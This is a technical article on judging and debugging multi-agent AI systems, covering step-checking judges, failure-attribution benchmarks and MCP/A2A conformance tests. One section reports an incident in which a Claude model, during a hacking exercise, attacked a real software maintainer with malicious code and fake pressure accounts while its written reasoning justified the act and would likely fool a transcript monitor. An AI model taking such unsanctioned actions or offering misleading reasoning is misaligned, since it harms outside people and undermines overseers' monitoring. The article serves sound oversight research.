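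The small open-weight model Qwen 2.5 14B was used as two judges. One received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The other, the step checker, received the whole trace and an instruction to check every step. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, was given the same trace and instruction.

| Method | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Difference between paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
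| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Qwen, reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Qwen, every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Llama, every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged. For example, an agent that issues a refund without checking eligibility tells the customer the same thing as one that checked. The reply-only judge flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, and flagged the matching clean runs just as often. The step checker flagged all 200 of these faults.

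The difference matters more when most runs are good. Suppose a service handles 1,000 runs, of which 50 are faulty. At the measured rates, the reply-only judge would flag about 31 of the faulty runs and 314 good ones, so an engineer checking the flagged runs would spend most of the effort on good ones. The step checker would flag about 43 of the faulty runs. It raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that result is also compatible with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, which would mean about 34 false alarms in this example.

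The judge's instructions also matter. When Mohammadi showed Qwen every step but asked only whether the reply was acceptable, the paired difference on the four kinds of fault fell from 1.00 to 0.69. But the step checker rarely compared the reply with the evidence. In one faulty run, the final message told the customer that the agent had cancelled a subscription. Nothing in the trace supported this, yet the judge approved the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Of four invented sentences, it caught one every time and the other three only once in 42 attempts. A separate check of the final message seems prudent, although Mohammadi did not test one.

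These results come from one simulated desk and two small models, and larger models may do much better. The paired test is easy to copy. The invoice team could take ten good traces, remove the call to `get_rate` from each, and check whether its judge flags the altered traces more often than the originals.

### Judges that share the agents' blind spots

A judge may overlook the same things as the agent it judges, especially if both run on the same model. Of the 60 episodes that Qwen ran itself, the rules and the outcome check identified 13 as faulty, but Qwen as step checker flagged only six of those. In the seven it missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and replied as if it had resolved the case. The same judge caught 44 of 50 scripted runs that Mohammadi had cut short. Those runs stopped in a different way, so self-judging may not fully explain the difference.

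*iOSWorld* makes a more direct comparison, but on only 32 runs, all by GPT-5.4 Mini. A Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than a judge from the agent's own model family did. Choosing a judge from another provider is an easy precaution, though the evidence for it is limited.

Asking the same judge several times helps less. Mohammadi took the majority verdict of three answers, which tripled the cost with no measurable gain. The majority verdict missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases the judge had not flagged the run in any of its three answers.

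### Human reading

People are the most expensive judges, so they are best used to check the cheaper methods and decide doubtful cases. *The Helpful Agent Problem* describes a sensible procedure. The researchers drew 50 tasks at random, at most one from each run. Two researchers labelled the raw transcripts independently, then settled their disagreements without looking at the model judge's verdicts.

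The sample should include runs that the judge passed, or silent failures will go unnoticed. If the owner of the invoice team reads 30 randomly chosen approved runs and finds nothing wrong, up to about 10% of approved runs could still be faulty, by the rule for clean tests. Reading 30 a month would give a much tighter bound within a year, provided the system doesn't change.

At large scale, simple scans have to rule out most traces before any closer review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had reached outside systems without permission. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. Reading just those would have taken people about 1.5 million hours, at ten minutes each.

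The wider search found no further incidents of similar severity. However, a judge can only find incidents in the traces it receives, and an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one incident because the AI agent that assembled the transcripts overlooked some that belonged in the set.

### Judging a run before it ends

Blocking a bad payment is more useful than reporting it after the company has paid the invoice. A program can apply fixed rules during a run by checking each proposed tool call against the trace so far and blocking any call that breaks a rule. A required-step rule is harder to enforce this way, because the missing call might still come. The owner can often rewrite it as an order rule, which here would block delivery of a total for foreign invoices until some agent has called `get_rate`.

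Elkoussy and Perez tested two ways of blocking calls with seven models on procedures built from simple arithmetic tools. The gentler method blocked a bad call and explained why, but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged. Compliance improved for five models, and correct answers increased by about 2 percentage points on average. The stricter method ended the run after three violations of the same rule. It gave the worst results for four models because they had no chance to recover. A warning is therefore a better first response for most rules, though a team would still want a hard block on deleting records.

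LumiMAS, by Solomon and colleagues, detects unusual behavior rather than specific violations. It uses three autoencoders, small neural networks that compress data and then try to reconstruct it. One learns each agent's usual running time, token count and tool use, another learns patterns in the text that the agents' models produce, and the third combines the two. A network trained on normal runs reconstructs an unusual run badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

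Two language-model agents then examine the suspicious log. The first assigns the problem to a category and can choose "benign" to dismiss a false alarm. The second looks for the agent that introduced the problem. Because the detectors are small, the system does not need to call a large model at every step, which keeps delay and cost low enough for a live service.

A detector that looks for unusual runs can flag a good run or miss a bad one. LumiMAS could miss the lost currency conversion, for example, especially if the planner had also left it out in the runs that trained the detectors. A new model or a rewritten instruction also changes what is normal, so the team would have to retrain the detectors after each update.

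### When the written reasoning misleads

Many agents write down their reasoning before they act, and a judge can use it. Mohammadi cites earlier work in which monitors that read a model's reasoning did far better than those that saw only its actions and outputs. But written reasoning may not reflect what drove an action, as an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests.

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts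 to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model had written that the maintainer was a simulated part of the exercise.

Someone reading the trace might conclude that this false belief caused the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the scenario with changed facts. In long runs, a summary periodically replaces the conversation, so the researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They tried different numbers of additions, up to 16, and then let the model continue with simulated tool results so that nothing reached the internet.

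With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. Yet it still attacked in every run with all 16 additions, and in three of 25 runs when the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Its stated belief therefore does not explain the attack well. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they acknowledge that much of their evidence is the model's own statements.

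A judge that relies on such reasoning may approve the action. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, would probably have missed a similar case in the company's own tests because the model's reasoning appeared to justify what it did. A team can reduce this risk by having the judge assess the tool calls and the agent's permissions before it reads the agent's explanation. A rule forbidding calls that create accounts on outside services would have flagged the fake accounts regardless of the model's explanation.

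## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

A judge can establish that the invoice run failed, but the owner still has to decide which agent to repair. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and the step that caused a failed run. Most studies look for the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, define it through altered runs:

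*d* = min { *t* : Ω(*R*ₜ) = 1 }

Here *R*ₜ is the run produced by replacing the action at step *t* with a correct one, keeping the earlier steps unchanged and rerunning the later ones. Ω is 1 if that run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The definition treats each altered run as having a fixed outcome, although real agents may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

### Where an error appears and where it starts

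Here is the failed invoice run in five steps.

| Step | Agent | What it did | Would correcting this step have saved the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Listed five requirements and left out the currency conversion | Yes |
| 2 | Coder | Read the invoices, some of them in dollars | No, it read them correctly |
| 3 | Coder | Wrote a script that adds every amount as if it were in euros | Yes, if it had converted the dollars unasked |
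| 4 | Reviewer | Tested the five listed requirements and approved the script | Yes, if it had noticed the two currencies |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Delivered the wrong total | Only by redoing the other agents' work |

The decisive step is step 1, and the coder met every requirement it received. An engineer who works backwards from the wrong total may still blame the coder, because the first mistake they find is in the script.

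Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead place the blame at the point where failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch a mistake and misses it, they blame that agent. Suppose the reviewer had received the user's original request and been told to check the script against it. Step 4 would then be at fault under their rule, while step 1 would still be at fault under the first definition.

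### Who&When and the progress since

The first benchmark for this task was Who&When, published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from two systems. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 126 of them, averaging about nine steps each. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists, produced the other 58, averaging about 29 steps each. Human experts labelled each run with one responsible agent and one decisive step.

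Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, given the log of what the agents wrote, named the right agent in 51% to 54% of runs but the right step in only 12.5% to 13.5%. Choosing a step at random does about as well. In tests for *ReCast*, it was right 16% of the time on the shorter runs and 6% on the longer ones.

Later methods have raised these figures considerably. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) compare several of them in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives figures for FAMAS, which repeats the failed task many times and looks for actions associated with failure. The table shows how often each method found the labelled step.

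| Method | Diagnosing model | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole log | Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 22% |
| AgenTracer | Qwen3 8B, trained for the task | 37% | 21% |
| ReCast | Qwen3.5 27B with a trained scorer | 45% | 33% |
| Adaptive influence graph | Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 29% |
| FAMAS | None needed to choose the step | 24% | 41% |

Bakish and colleagues list FAMAS as a method with access to the correct answer, so its 41% is not directly comparable with the other figures. Among methods without that access, the best results for naming the agent are 71% on the shorter runs and 72% on the longer ones.

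The benchmark is too small to rank methods that score within a few points of one another. On the 58 longer runs, ReCast and the influence graph differ by about two runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tested Claude Opus 5 on the logs of longer runs. The model found the labelled step in 36% of a 28-run sample, compared with 22% of all 58 runs in the other study.

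### What agents' inputs add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of its failures, developers cannot reliably identify the responsible agent and step from this record. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 380 complete runs, of which 220 failed.

| System | Design | Tasks | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | A new team for each task | General assistant problems | 147 | 85 |
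| Magentic-One | An orchestrator and fixed specialists | General assistant problems | 149 | 91 |
| SWE-Agent | One agent with separate planning and tool modules | Repairs to real software | 84 | 44 |

A small program between the agents and the model provider copied every request and response, so the agents needed no changes. Each step in a trace contains the full input, the output and any tool results. A separate description lists the agents' standing instructions, their tools and the system's code. Every trace comes with a runnable copy of the system, so a researcher can restart the run with an altered step.

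Three people with experience debugging such systems labelled the failures. Their independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

Chen and colleagues measured the value of the extra records by removing parts of them. The diagnosing model, GPT-4o, had the correct answer to the task and could use a tool to open individual steps.

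| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Only the agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |

This is the most direct evidence that white-box tracing helps engineers find faults. Adding the inputs to an otherwise complete record raised step accuracy by 11 percentage points. The researchers report a 76% improvement in step accuracy, but that figure is relative and includes the effect of adding a description of the system. The absolute gain is 13 points, or the correct step found in about 29 more of the 220 failures. They also conclude that finding the step depends more on full records than finding the agent does, but the losses in accuracy are nearly equal, at 13 points for the step and 12 for the agent.

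Even with everything visible, GPT-4o chose the wrong step 70% of the time. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a current model. *ReCast* reports that three newer models, prompted directly, found the step that caused the failure in at most 29% of Captain-Agent's failures and 19% of Magentic-One's, so a newer model alone may not solve the problem. A team should store its agents' inputs but should not expect a model to diagnose most failures correctly from them.

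### Reading the log whole or by halves

The simplest method is to give a model the whole log and ask which agent and step caused the failure. A variant is to show the model the log one step at a time and stop at the first step it labels decisive, so a single false positive ends the search.

Another variant searches by halves.

1. Ask the model whether the decisive step lies in the first or the second half of the run.
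2. Discard the other half.
3. Repeat until one step remains.

Halving a 30-step run takes only five questions, but one wrong answer discards the true cause. If each answer is right with probability *q*, the search succeeds with probability *q*⁵. On TraceElephant, halving found the right step 13% of the time, compared with 28% for reading the whole log. For a 30-step run, a 13% success rate corresponds to a *q* of about 0.66. Programmers use the same search successfully to find the change that broke a program, because they can run a test to determine reliably which half to keep, whereas the model has to guess.

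### Turning the trace into an influence graph

Early mistakes are especially hard to find. GPT-4o, tested on Magentic-One's failures in TraceElephant, found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. An influence graph links each piece of work to the earlier work it relied on, so a model can trace an error back to its origin. Bakish and colleagues' method has four stages.

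1. A model groups the log into actions and records what each one received and produced.
2. It draws a link from an earlier action to a later one if the later action reused something connected with the failure. The link records what the later action inherited and what went wrong as a result.
3. Another model checks the graph against the log and corrects it, for up to three rounds.
4. A further model starts from a suspicious action and follows the links backwards. It shifts the blame to an earlier action only if the original log confirms that the later action's output contains the error described on the link.

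In the invoice run, the script's requirements come from the planner's list. The model would check the log to confirm that the script lacks the conversion, as described in the link, and then move the blame from the coder to the planner.

On the shorter Who&When runs, Claude Opus 5's step accuracy was 46% with the raw log, 49% when a program grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, 52% with a simpler graph, and 55% with the full method. Older models gained much more from grouping. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 21% to 48%, so grouping is a good first change to try for a team with a weaker model. The full method uses more tokens because it builds and checks a graph for every failure.

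Following links backwards can also lead past the step that introduced the error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly found that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. That agent introduced the error, even though the information came from the program.

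BLADE therefore checks how each agent used what it received. For each step, a model selects up to two earlier steps that the step probably relied on. It then classifies each handoff, for example as faithful use, a new misreading, an error passed on or an error repaired. A final judgment uses these findings but can choose any step as the decisive one. On 1,228 failed runs, BLADE identified the decisive step 2 to 11 percentage points more often than the same model reading the whole log. Linking steps alone gave mixed results, while classifying the handoffs added 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four sets of runs used to measure its effect separately.

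### Replaying the run with one step corrected

Counterfactual replay tests the suspected cause of a failure, which the methods so far infer from the record of the run. AgenTracer's version works through a failed run from the beginning.

1. A model receives the trace, any error messages and the correct answer to the task.
2. It proposes a small correction to the first step that does not give away the answer.
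3. The system runs again from that step with the correction in place.
4. If the new run succeeds, the corrected step becomes the label. Otherwise, the procedure moves on to the next step.

This follows the definition of a decisive step closely, but a chance success can end the search too early. Suppose a failed run has a 5% chance of succeeding on each new attempt, whatever the correction, and the true cause is step 11. The chance that at least one of the ten earlier attempts succeeds by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The published procedure makes one attempt per step, so some of its labels probably point to a step before the true cause.

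Chen and colleagues use a model to name up to three steps that may have caused the failure and predict what each would have produced without the mistake. The system then replays the run from each candidate step with an instruction to avoid the mistake, and the model checks whether the next three steps match its prediction. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more correct answers across 220 failures. The researchers stopped after three steps because later ones vary for unrelated reasons, so the check shows whether the agents' behavior improved in those steps but not whether the task would have succeeded.

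### Training on injected errors

Labelling failures by hand is slow, so several groups create failures with known causes. *Aegis*, by Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), starts from successful runs of six multi-agent frameworks on six sets of tasks. A model then makes one or more agents commit an error from the MAST taxonomy by altering what an agent reads or replacing what it writes. *Aegis* keeps only the runs that then fail, which gives 9,533 labelled failures. The labels identify the faulty agents and the kinds of error, but not the steps where the errors occurred.

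The researchers set the agents' temperature to 0 so they could attribute any new failure to the injected error. Hosted models' outputs can still vary at that setting, so a few runs may have failed for other reasons. If a run contains two injected errors, the label lists both, even if one did no harm. Models trained on these runs nevertheless became better at attributing the natural failures in Who&When.

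Zhang and colleagues combined injected errors with their replay labels to produce more than 2,000 examples, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model, AgenTracer, on them. Giving the model's diagnoses to existing multi-agent systems as feedback improved their performance by 4.8% to 14.2%. Chen and colleagues found no runnable release of AgenTracer and could not match its published accuracy with their own version. Without special training, Claude Opus 5 now does better than AgenTracer on Who&When.

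Injected errors are easier to find than natural ones. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, contains 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. *ReCast* found 91% of the decisive steps in a held-out part of this benchmark after training on the rest, compared with 45% and 33% for the natural failures in the two parts of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no such training, found 64% when given the injected failures one step at a time, but 32% and 19% on Who&When. A tool's accuracy on injected errors is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a team's own failures.

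ReCast uses the internal activations of an open-weight model instead of asking a model for an answer. It passes the trace through the open-weight model and compares the activations for each step with the average for successful runs. A small trained network then ranks the steps. The method needs only the text of the trace, so the agents can run on any hosted model.

Zheng and colleagues found evidence that such internal numbers contain information that a model's answers leave out. On the shorter Who&When runs, a simple classifier that read the internal numbers of seven small models identified 37% to 48% of the decisive steps, while the models themselves identified at most 24% when prompted. But only the classifier had learned from labelled examples, so part of the gap may come from patterns in the labels, such as where decisive steps usually fall.

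### When several causes are defensible

All these accuracy figures assume that each failure has one correct label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called MP-Bench, for which three experts independently examined 289 runs and marked every step that contributed to failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16%, two marked 28% and only one marked 56%. The experts disagreed partly because they expected different strategies. For example, an agent that starts by writing code looks wrong to someone who would have searched the web first.

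A single label therefore limits the score that even a perfect method can reach. Suppose 40% of failures have two equally defensible steps, and the benchmark records one of them at random. A method that always gave a defensible answer would match the label only 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time. Published step accuracies may understate how often a diagnosis is useful, and gaps of a few points between methods are even weaker evidence that one is better. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers, even though the benchmark's errors were injected.

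Some studies also count answers close to the labelled step. Bakish and colleagues report that their method came within three steps of the label in 84% of the shorter runs. But those runs average only nine steps, and a window of three steps on either side of the label can cover seven of them.

MP-Bench goes further and argues that earlier studies found models weak at attribution mainly because they used single labels. Its evidence only partly supports this. MP-Bench asked each model three times to name the steps that caused a failure, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared this ranking with the experts' votes on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the shorter runs and 0.44 on the longer ones, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. Long runs therefore remain difficult even when several answers count. The experts also had a broader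 task than finding the earliest decisive step, so some of their disagreement may be about how many lesser mistakes to include. TraceElephant's annotators, who had to choose one step, agreed moderately well before any discussion.

When a failure has several defensible causes, knowing all of them can help someone repair the system, because some repairs prevent more failures than others. For example, showing the reviewer the user's original request might prevent more omissions than telling the planner to include every currency.

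### From a shortlist to a confirmed cause

No current method is accurate enough to choose the repair by itself, but several can narrow the search. The system's owner can then test the remaining candidates.

1. Check that an agent caused the failure. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), the researchers set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agents' behavior was not to blame.
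2. Give the full trace, including inputs, to models from two or three different providers and count how often they name each step. In the MP-Bench tests, mixing models gave better rankings than asking one model the same number of times in nearly every comparison.
3. Add any steps that broke a fixed rule. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, which derives such rules from tool definitions and company policies. It located failures 23.6% better than prompting alone on a benchmark of 115 failed runs.
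4. Keep about five candidates and write a small correction for each, without revealing the final answer.
5. Replay the run from each candidate, with and without the correction, and let it continue to the end if the outcome is cheap to check.

ReCast's top five steps included the step labelled as the cause in 78% of Captain-Agent's failures, so a shortlist of five will sometimes miss the cause. If no correction helps, the owner should add more steps to the list before concluding that the failure was random.

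Testing five candidates also creates five chances of a false alarm from luck. One remedy is to lower the accepted risk of a false alarm for each candidate from 5% to 1%. If one of ten uncorrected runs succeeds, at least eight of ten corrected runs must succeed to meet that standard. Testing all five candidates this way takes 100 partial runs, ten corrected and ten uncorrected for each.

The owner can use fewer runs by trying each correction three times, then testing only the most promising one with ten new runs and ten uncorrected ones. This takes 35 partial runs in total. Because the final test covers only one candidate, the 5% standard applies, and seven successes out of ten are enough if only one of the uncorrected runs succeeds. The candidate's first three runs don't count towards the seven, because the owner chose it for doing well in them.

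Correcting one step shows where this run went wrong, but the permanent fix is usually a change to an agent's instructions or inputs. The owner still has to test that change on other requests from the operational profile, because an instruction that makes the planner list every currency could make it omit something else.

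## Testing an implementation against its protocol's specification

Sometimes a run fails because of the code that connects the agents. Suppose the invoice team's orchestrator tries to cancel a review just after the reviewer has finished it. A2A requires the reviewer's server to return an error showing that the task has already ended. If the server confirms the cancellation instead, the orchestrator never collects the review, and nobody reads the reviewer's objection to the missing currency conversion.

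An implementation conforms to a protocol if it behaves as the protocol's specification requires. A conformance test checks one implementation against the specification, whereas trials between different products check whether two implementations work together. Most developers rely on a software development kit (SDK) to follow the specification. An SDK is a library that builds, reads and checks messages for them, so a defect in it can affect every agent built on it.

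### What a protocol fixes

The A2A Project divides its specification into three layers: data objects, operations on them, and bindings that carry those operations over a network. MCP has similar rules for tool calls. MCP and one of A2A's bindings use JSON-RPC, a format in which each request contains a method name and an identifier that the response repeats.

The table gives one rule of each kind. The A2A examples come from a builder's guide by Ghumare (2026), *A2A v1.0*. The MCP examples come from the MCP maintainers' post presenting the protocol's July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

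| What the protocol fixes | Example from MCP | Example from A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | Every request includes its protocol version | Each part of a Message holds text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data |
| Order of messages | A server may ask the user for input only while it is handling a request | In a stream of updates about a Task, the Task itself comes first |
| Task states | An optional extension handles long-running tasks | A completed Task accepts no further messages |
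| Errors | A server rejects a request whose headers and body disagree | Cancelling a finished Task returns `TaskNotCancelableError` |
| Authentication | A client checks which authorization server sent a response | An Agent Card explains how to authenticate |

The rules depend on the protocol version. Under the previous revision of MCP, a client opened each connection with an `initialize` exchange, and every later request carried the session identifier that the server had issued. The July revision removed both, so any copy of a server can handle any request. A test that requires the old exchange would fail a server that correctly implements the new revision.

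Specifications also use MUST for obligations, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for options. A tester can write a test for each MUST whose effect is visible from outside the program.

### From a MUST to a test

Since July 2026, MCP requests sent over HTTP have repeated the method and tool name in their headers, so gateways can route or block requests without reading the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This is safe only if the headers match the body. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, any server that processes the body MUST reject a mismatch with HTTP status 400 and error code −32020 (`HeaderMismatch`).

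Suppose the invoice team's gateway reads only the headers, allowing `get_rate` and blocking `delete_file`. The test sends the server a request that names one tool in the header and the other in the body. The file is a disposable copy, and the messages below omit irrelevant fields.

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: get_rate
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
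 "params": {"name": "delete_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "test-invoice.pdf"}}}
```

A server that follows the rule passes with this response:

```
HTTP/1.1 400 Bad Request

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "error": {"code": -32020,
           "message": "Header and body name different tools"}}
```

A server that never compares the two names fails:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
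 "result": {"content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Deleted test-invoice.pdf"}]}}
```

A complete test has four parts.

1. Send a request for `get_rate` with matching headers and confirm that it succeeds. Otherwise, a server that rejects everything would pass.
2. Send the mismatched request, with every other field valid.
3. Check both the status and the error code. A server might return 400 because the test left out a required field, without ever comparing the names.
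4. Check that the file still exists, since a server could run the tool first and report the error afterwards.

The error code has to match the version too. The changelog for the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reserves codes −32020 to −32099 for the specification and leaves −32000 to −32019 to implementations. `HeaderMismatch` was −32001 in earlier drafts, which an SDK might already use for something else.

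### The official MCP suite

*MCP Conformance Test Framework*, from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, describes the project's free test suite. To test a server, the suite connects to it as a client, sends requests and checks the responses. To test a client, the suite starts its own server, launches the client with that server's address, and records and checks the messages the client sends.

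The suite consists of scenarios, such as calling a tool, reading a resource or logging in through an authorization server. Each scenario contains one or more checks. The suite passes the scenario's name to the client program, so a scripted test client can run the matching steps without using a language model to choose them.

Servers need a script as well. In *SDKs Tiering System*, Harper and Weinberger (2025) proposed scoring the SDKs and asked for each one to include an "everything server" with a set list of tools, such as one that returns text and one that returns an image. The score is therefore based on this example server. A company that builds its own server on the same SDK can still break the protocol's rules in its own code, so it should run the suite again on that server, perhaps with the test tools added. In September 2026, Carleton (2026), a core maintainer of MCP, presented a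 hosted version of the tests for clients and servers already in use.

Developers can give the suite a list of scenarios that they expect to fail. The command then reports failure only if another scenario fails or a listed one passes, so developers must keep the list up to date. Because a successful result can include known failures, a buyer should ask for the list.

Some scenarios also run but don't count towards the score. *Conformance evidence*, a record published with an MCP library for the Elixir programming language, gives the full results of one run in August 2026 that used no list of expected failures.

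| Revision tested | Scored scenarios passed | Unscored scenarios passed | Individual checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 37 of 37 | 4 of 13 | 161 of 191 |
| November 2025 | 30 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 80 of 80 |

The command reported success for both revisions. All 30 failed checks concerned the optional extension for long-running tasks, which the library disables and does not advertise. The perfect score is fair, but it does not cover long-running tasks, so a team that needs them would have to check for support separately.

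The same record shows why one run is not enough. In an earlier version of the library, two of the 80 checks failed in one full run, although both scenarios passed when the developers ran them alone. The checks failed because the server sometimes sent a request before a new connection was ready. After the repair, ten full runs in a row passed, but by the rule for clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

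A useful test report identifies the specification revision, the test suite version and the exact code under test. In *OpenAgenet*, a design for infrastructure that connects agents, Xu (2026) adds the configuration, fixed inputs and expected results to this list. Xu also warns that a successful call to one deployment does not prove that the protocol is implemented correctly.

### SDK tiers and the rule for new features

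The MCP project sorts its official SDKs into three tiers, based partly on their pass rate in the conformance suite. The table lists the main requirements from Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*.

| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate in required tests | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| Support for new protocol features | Before the new version's release | Within six months | No commitment |
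| Repair of critical bugs | Within seven days | Within two weeks | No requirement |

The pass rate excludes experimental features, extensions, pending tests and tests whose correctness someone has formally disputed. An SDK can lose Tier 1 status if any test fails continuously for four weeks. A 100% pass rate does not guarantee Tier 1, because the criteria also cover maintenance and documentation. The Ruby SDK had a 100% pass rate when it met the requirements for Tier 2, and Model Context Protocol (2026) later announced the SDK's promotion to Tier 1.

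Tier 2 is the hardest tier for a builder to interpret. An SDK that passes 80% of the tests might fail a few in every area or most of the authentication tests, so the list of failed tests is more informative than the tier. The suite also runs on each SDK's main development branch, which may differ from the version a team has installed.

A pass rate means little if the tests lag behind the specification. Anyone who wants to change the Model Context Protocol (MCP) writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Previously, a proposal could become final without any tests, and each SDK's maintainers implemented it from the English text. SEP-2484 reports that later tests sometimes revealed disagreements between two supposedly compliant SDKs. It therefore sets three conditions for any proposal that changes externally visible behavior.

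- The conformance suite includes a scenario for the proposal.
- A traceability file lists every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal and matches each one with a check or a reason for leaving it out.
- The proposal's reference implementation passes the scenario.

A failed SHOULD provision counts as a warning, and a MAY provision needs no entry. If a test contradicts the specification, the bug is in the test. SDK scores use a fixed release of the suite, so a newly added check cannot immediately lower an SDK's tier.

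The traceability file makes gaps easy to see. In the SEP's example, if a proposal has ten MUSTs and eight exclusions, either it is hard to test or its author stopped early. But the proposal's sponsor decides what counts as a requirement and does not have to review the test code, so a complete file can still point to weak checks. The rule is also not retroactive, so older features may still lack tests.

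According to Carleton, the revision of 28 July 2026 was the first released under this rule. The project froze the text on 21 May and gave SDK maintainers ten weeks to try it; Harper and Weinberger had expected two weeks. All four SDKs then in Tier 1 (TypeScript, Python, Go and C#) supported the revision on the day it appeared. This is good evidence that the process works on schedule, but it does not show whether the SDKs now disagree less often.

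### A2A's compatibility kit

A2A has a test suite of its own. The A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* sorts its tests into five categories.

| Category | When an agent has to pass | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Always | JSON-RPC format, required fields in the Agent Card, sending messages, retrieving and cancelling tasks |
| Capabilities | If its Agent Card declares the feature | Streaming, push notifications, files, authentication methods |
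| Transport equivalence | If it offers more than one binding | The same results and error codes over each binding |
| Quality | Optional | Simultaneous requests, unusual characters, extreme values |
| Features | Optional | Convenience features and protocol extensions |

An agent that declares few features skips many of the tests, and one that declares a feature it lacks will fail. The kit then assigns a compliance level, and an agent that fails any mandatory test is non-compliant. To reach the "recommended" level, which the kit describes as production-ready, an agent must pass all the mandatory tests, 85% of the capability tests and 75% of the quality tests. It can therefore reach this level while failing up to 15% of the tests for features it advertises. By default, the kit's command reports failure if any capability test fails, so a builder should rely on that result instead of the level.

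The task tests depend on A2A's list of states. Ghumare explains that in version 1.0, a Task is active when it is submitted or working, and paused when it needs input or authorization. The four terminal states are completed, failed, canceled and rejected. A ninth value, "unspecified", is a technical placeholder. Sending a message to a Task in any terminal state must return `UnsupportedOperationError`, and cancelling it must return `TaskNotCancelableError`, so a tester has eight error cases to check.

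The mandatory tests for cancelling tasks can expose such mistakes. *Changelog* (2026), the release notes of an A2A library for Elixir, lists several fixes in the first version to pass every category of the kit. The library began to reject messages that lacked an identifier or content, as well as attempts to cancel a task that was already completed, canceled or failed. The notes do not mention cancelling rejected tasks, so a team using version 1.0 would want to test that case itself.

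A server can also block illegal state changes by its own agent. ADK-Rust's *adk-server 1.0.0* checks each proposed state change against a list of allowed ones, so a failed task cannot go back to working. Version 1.0 of A2A has similar rules for streams of updates. Sending a status update before the Task, a Message after it, or more than one Message now causes an `InvalidAgentResponseError`.

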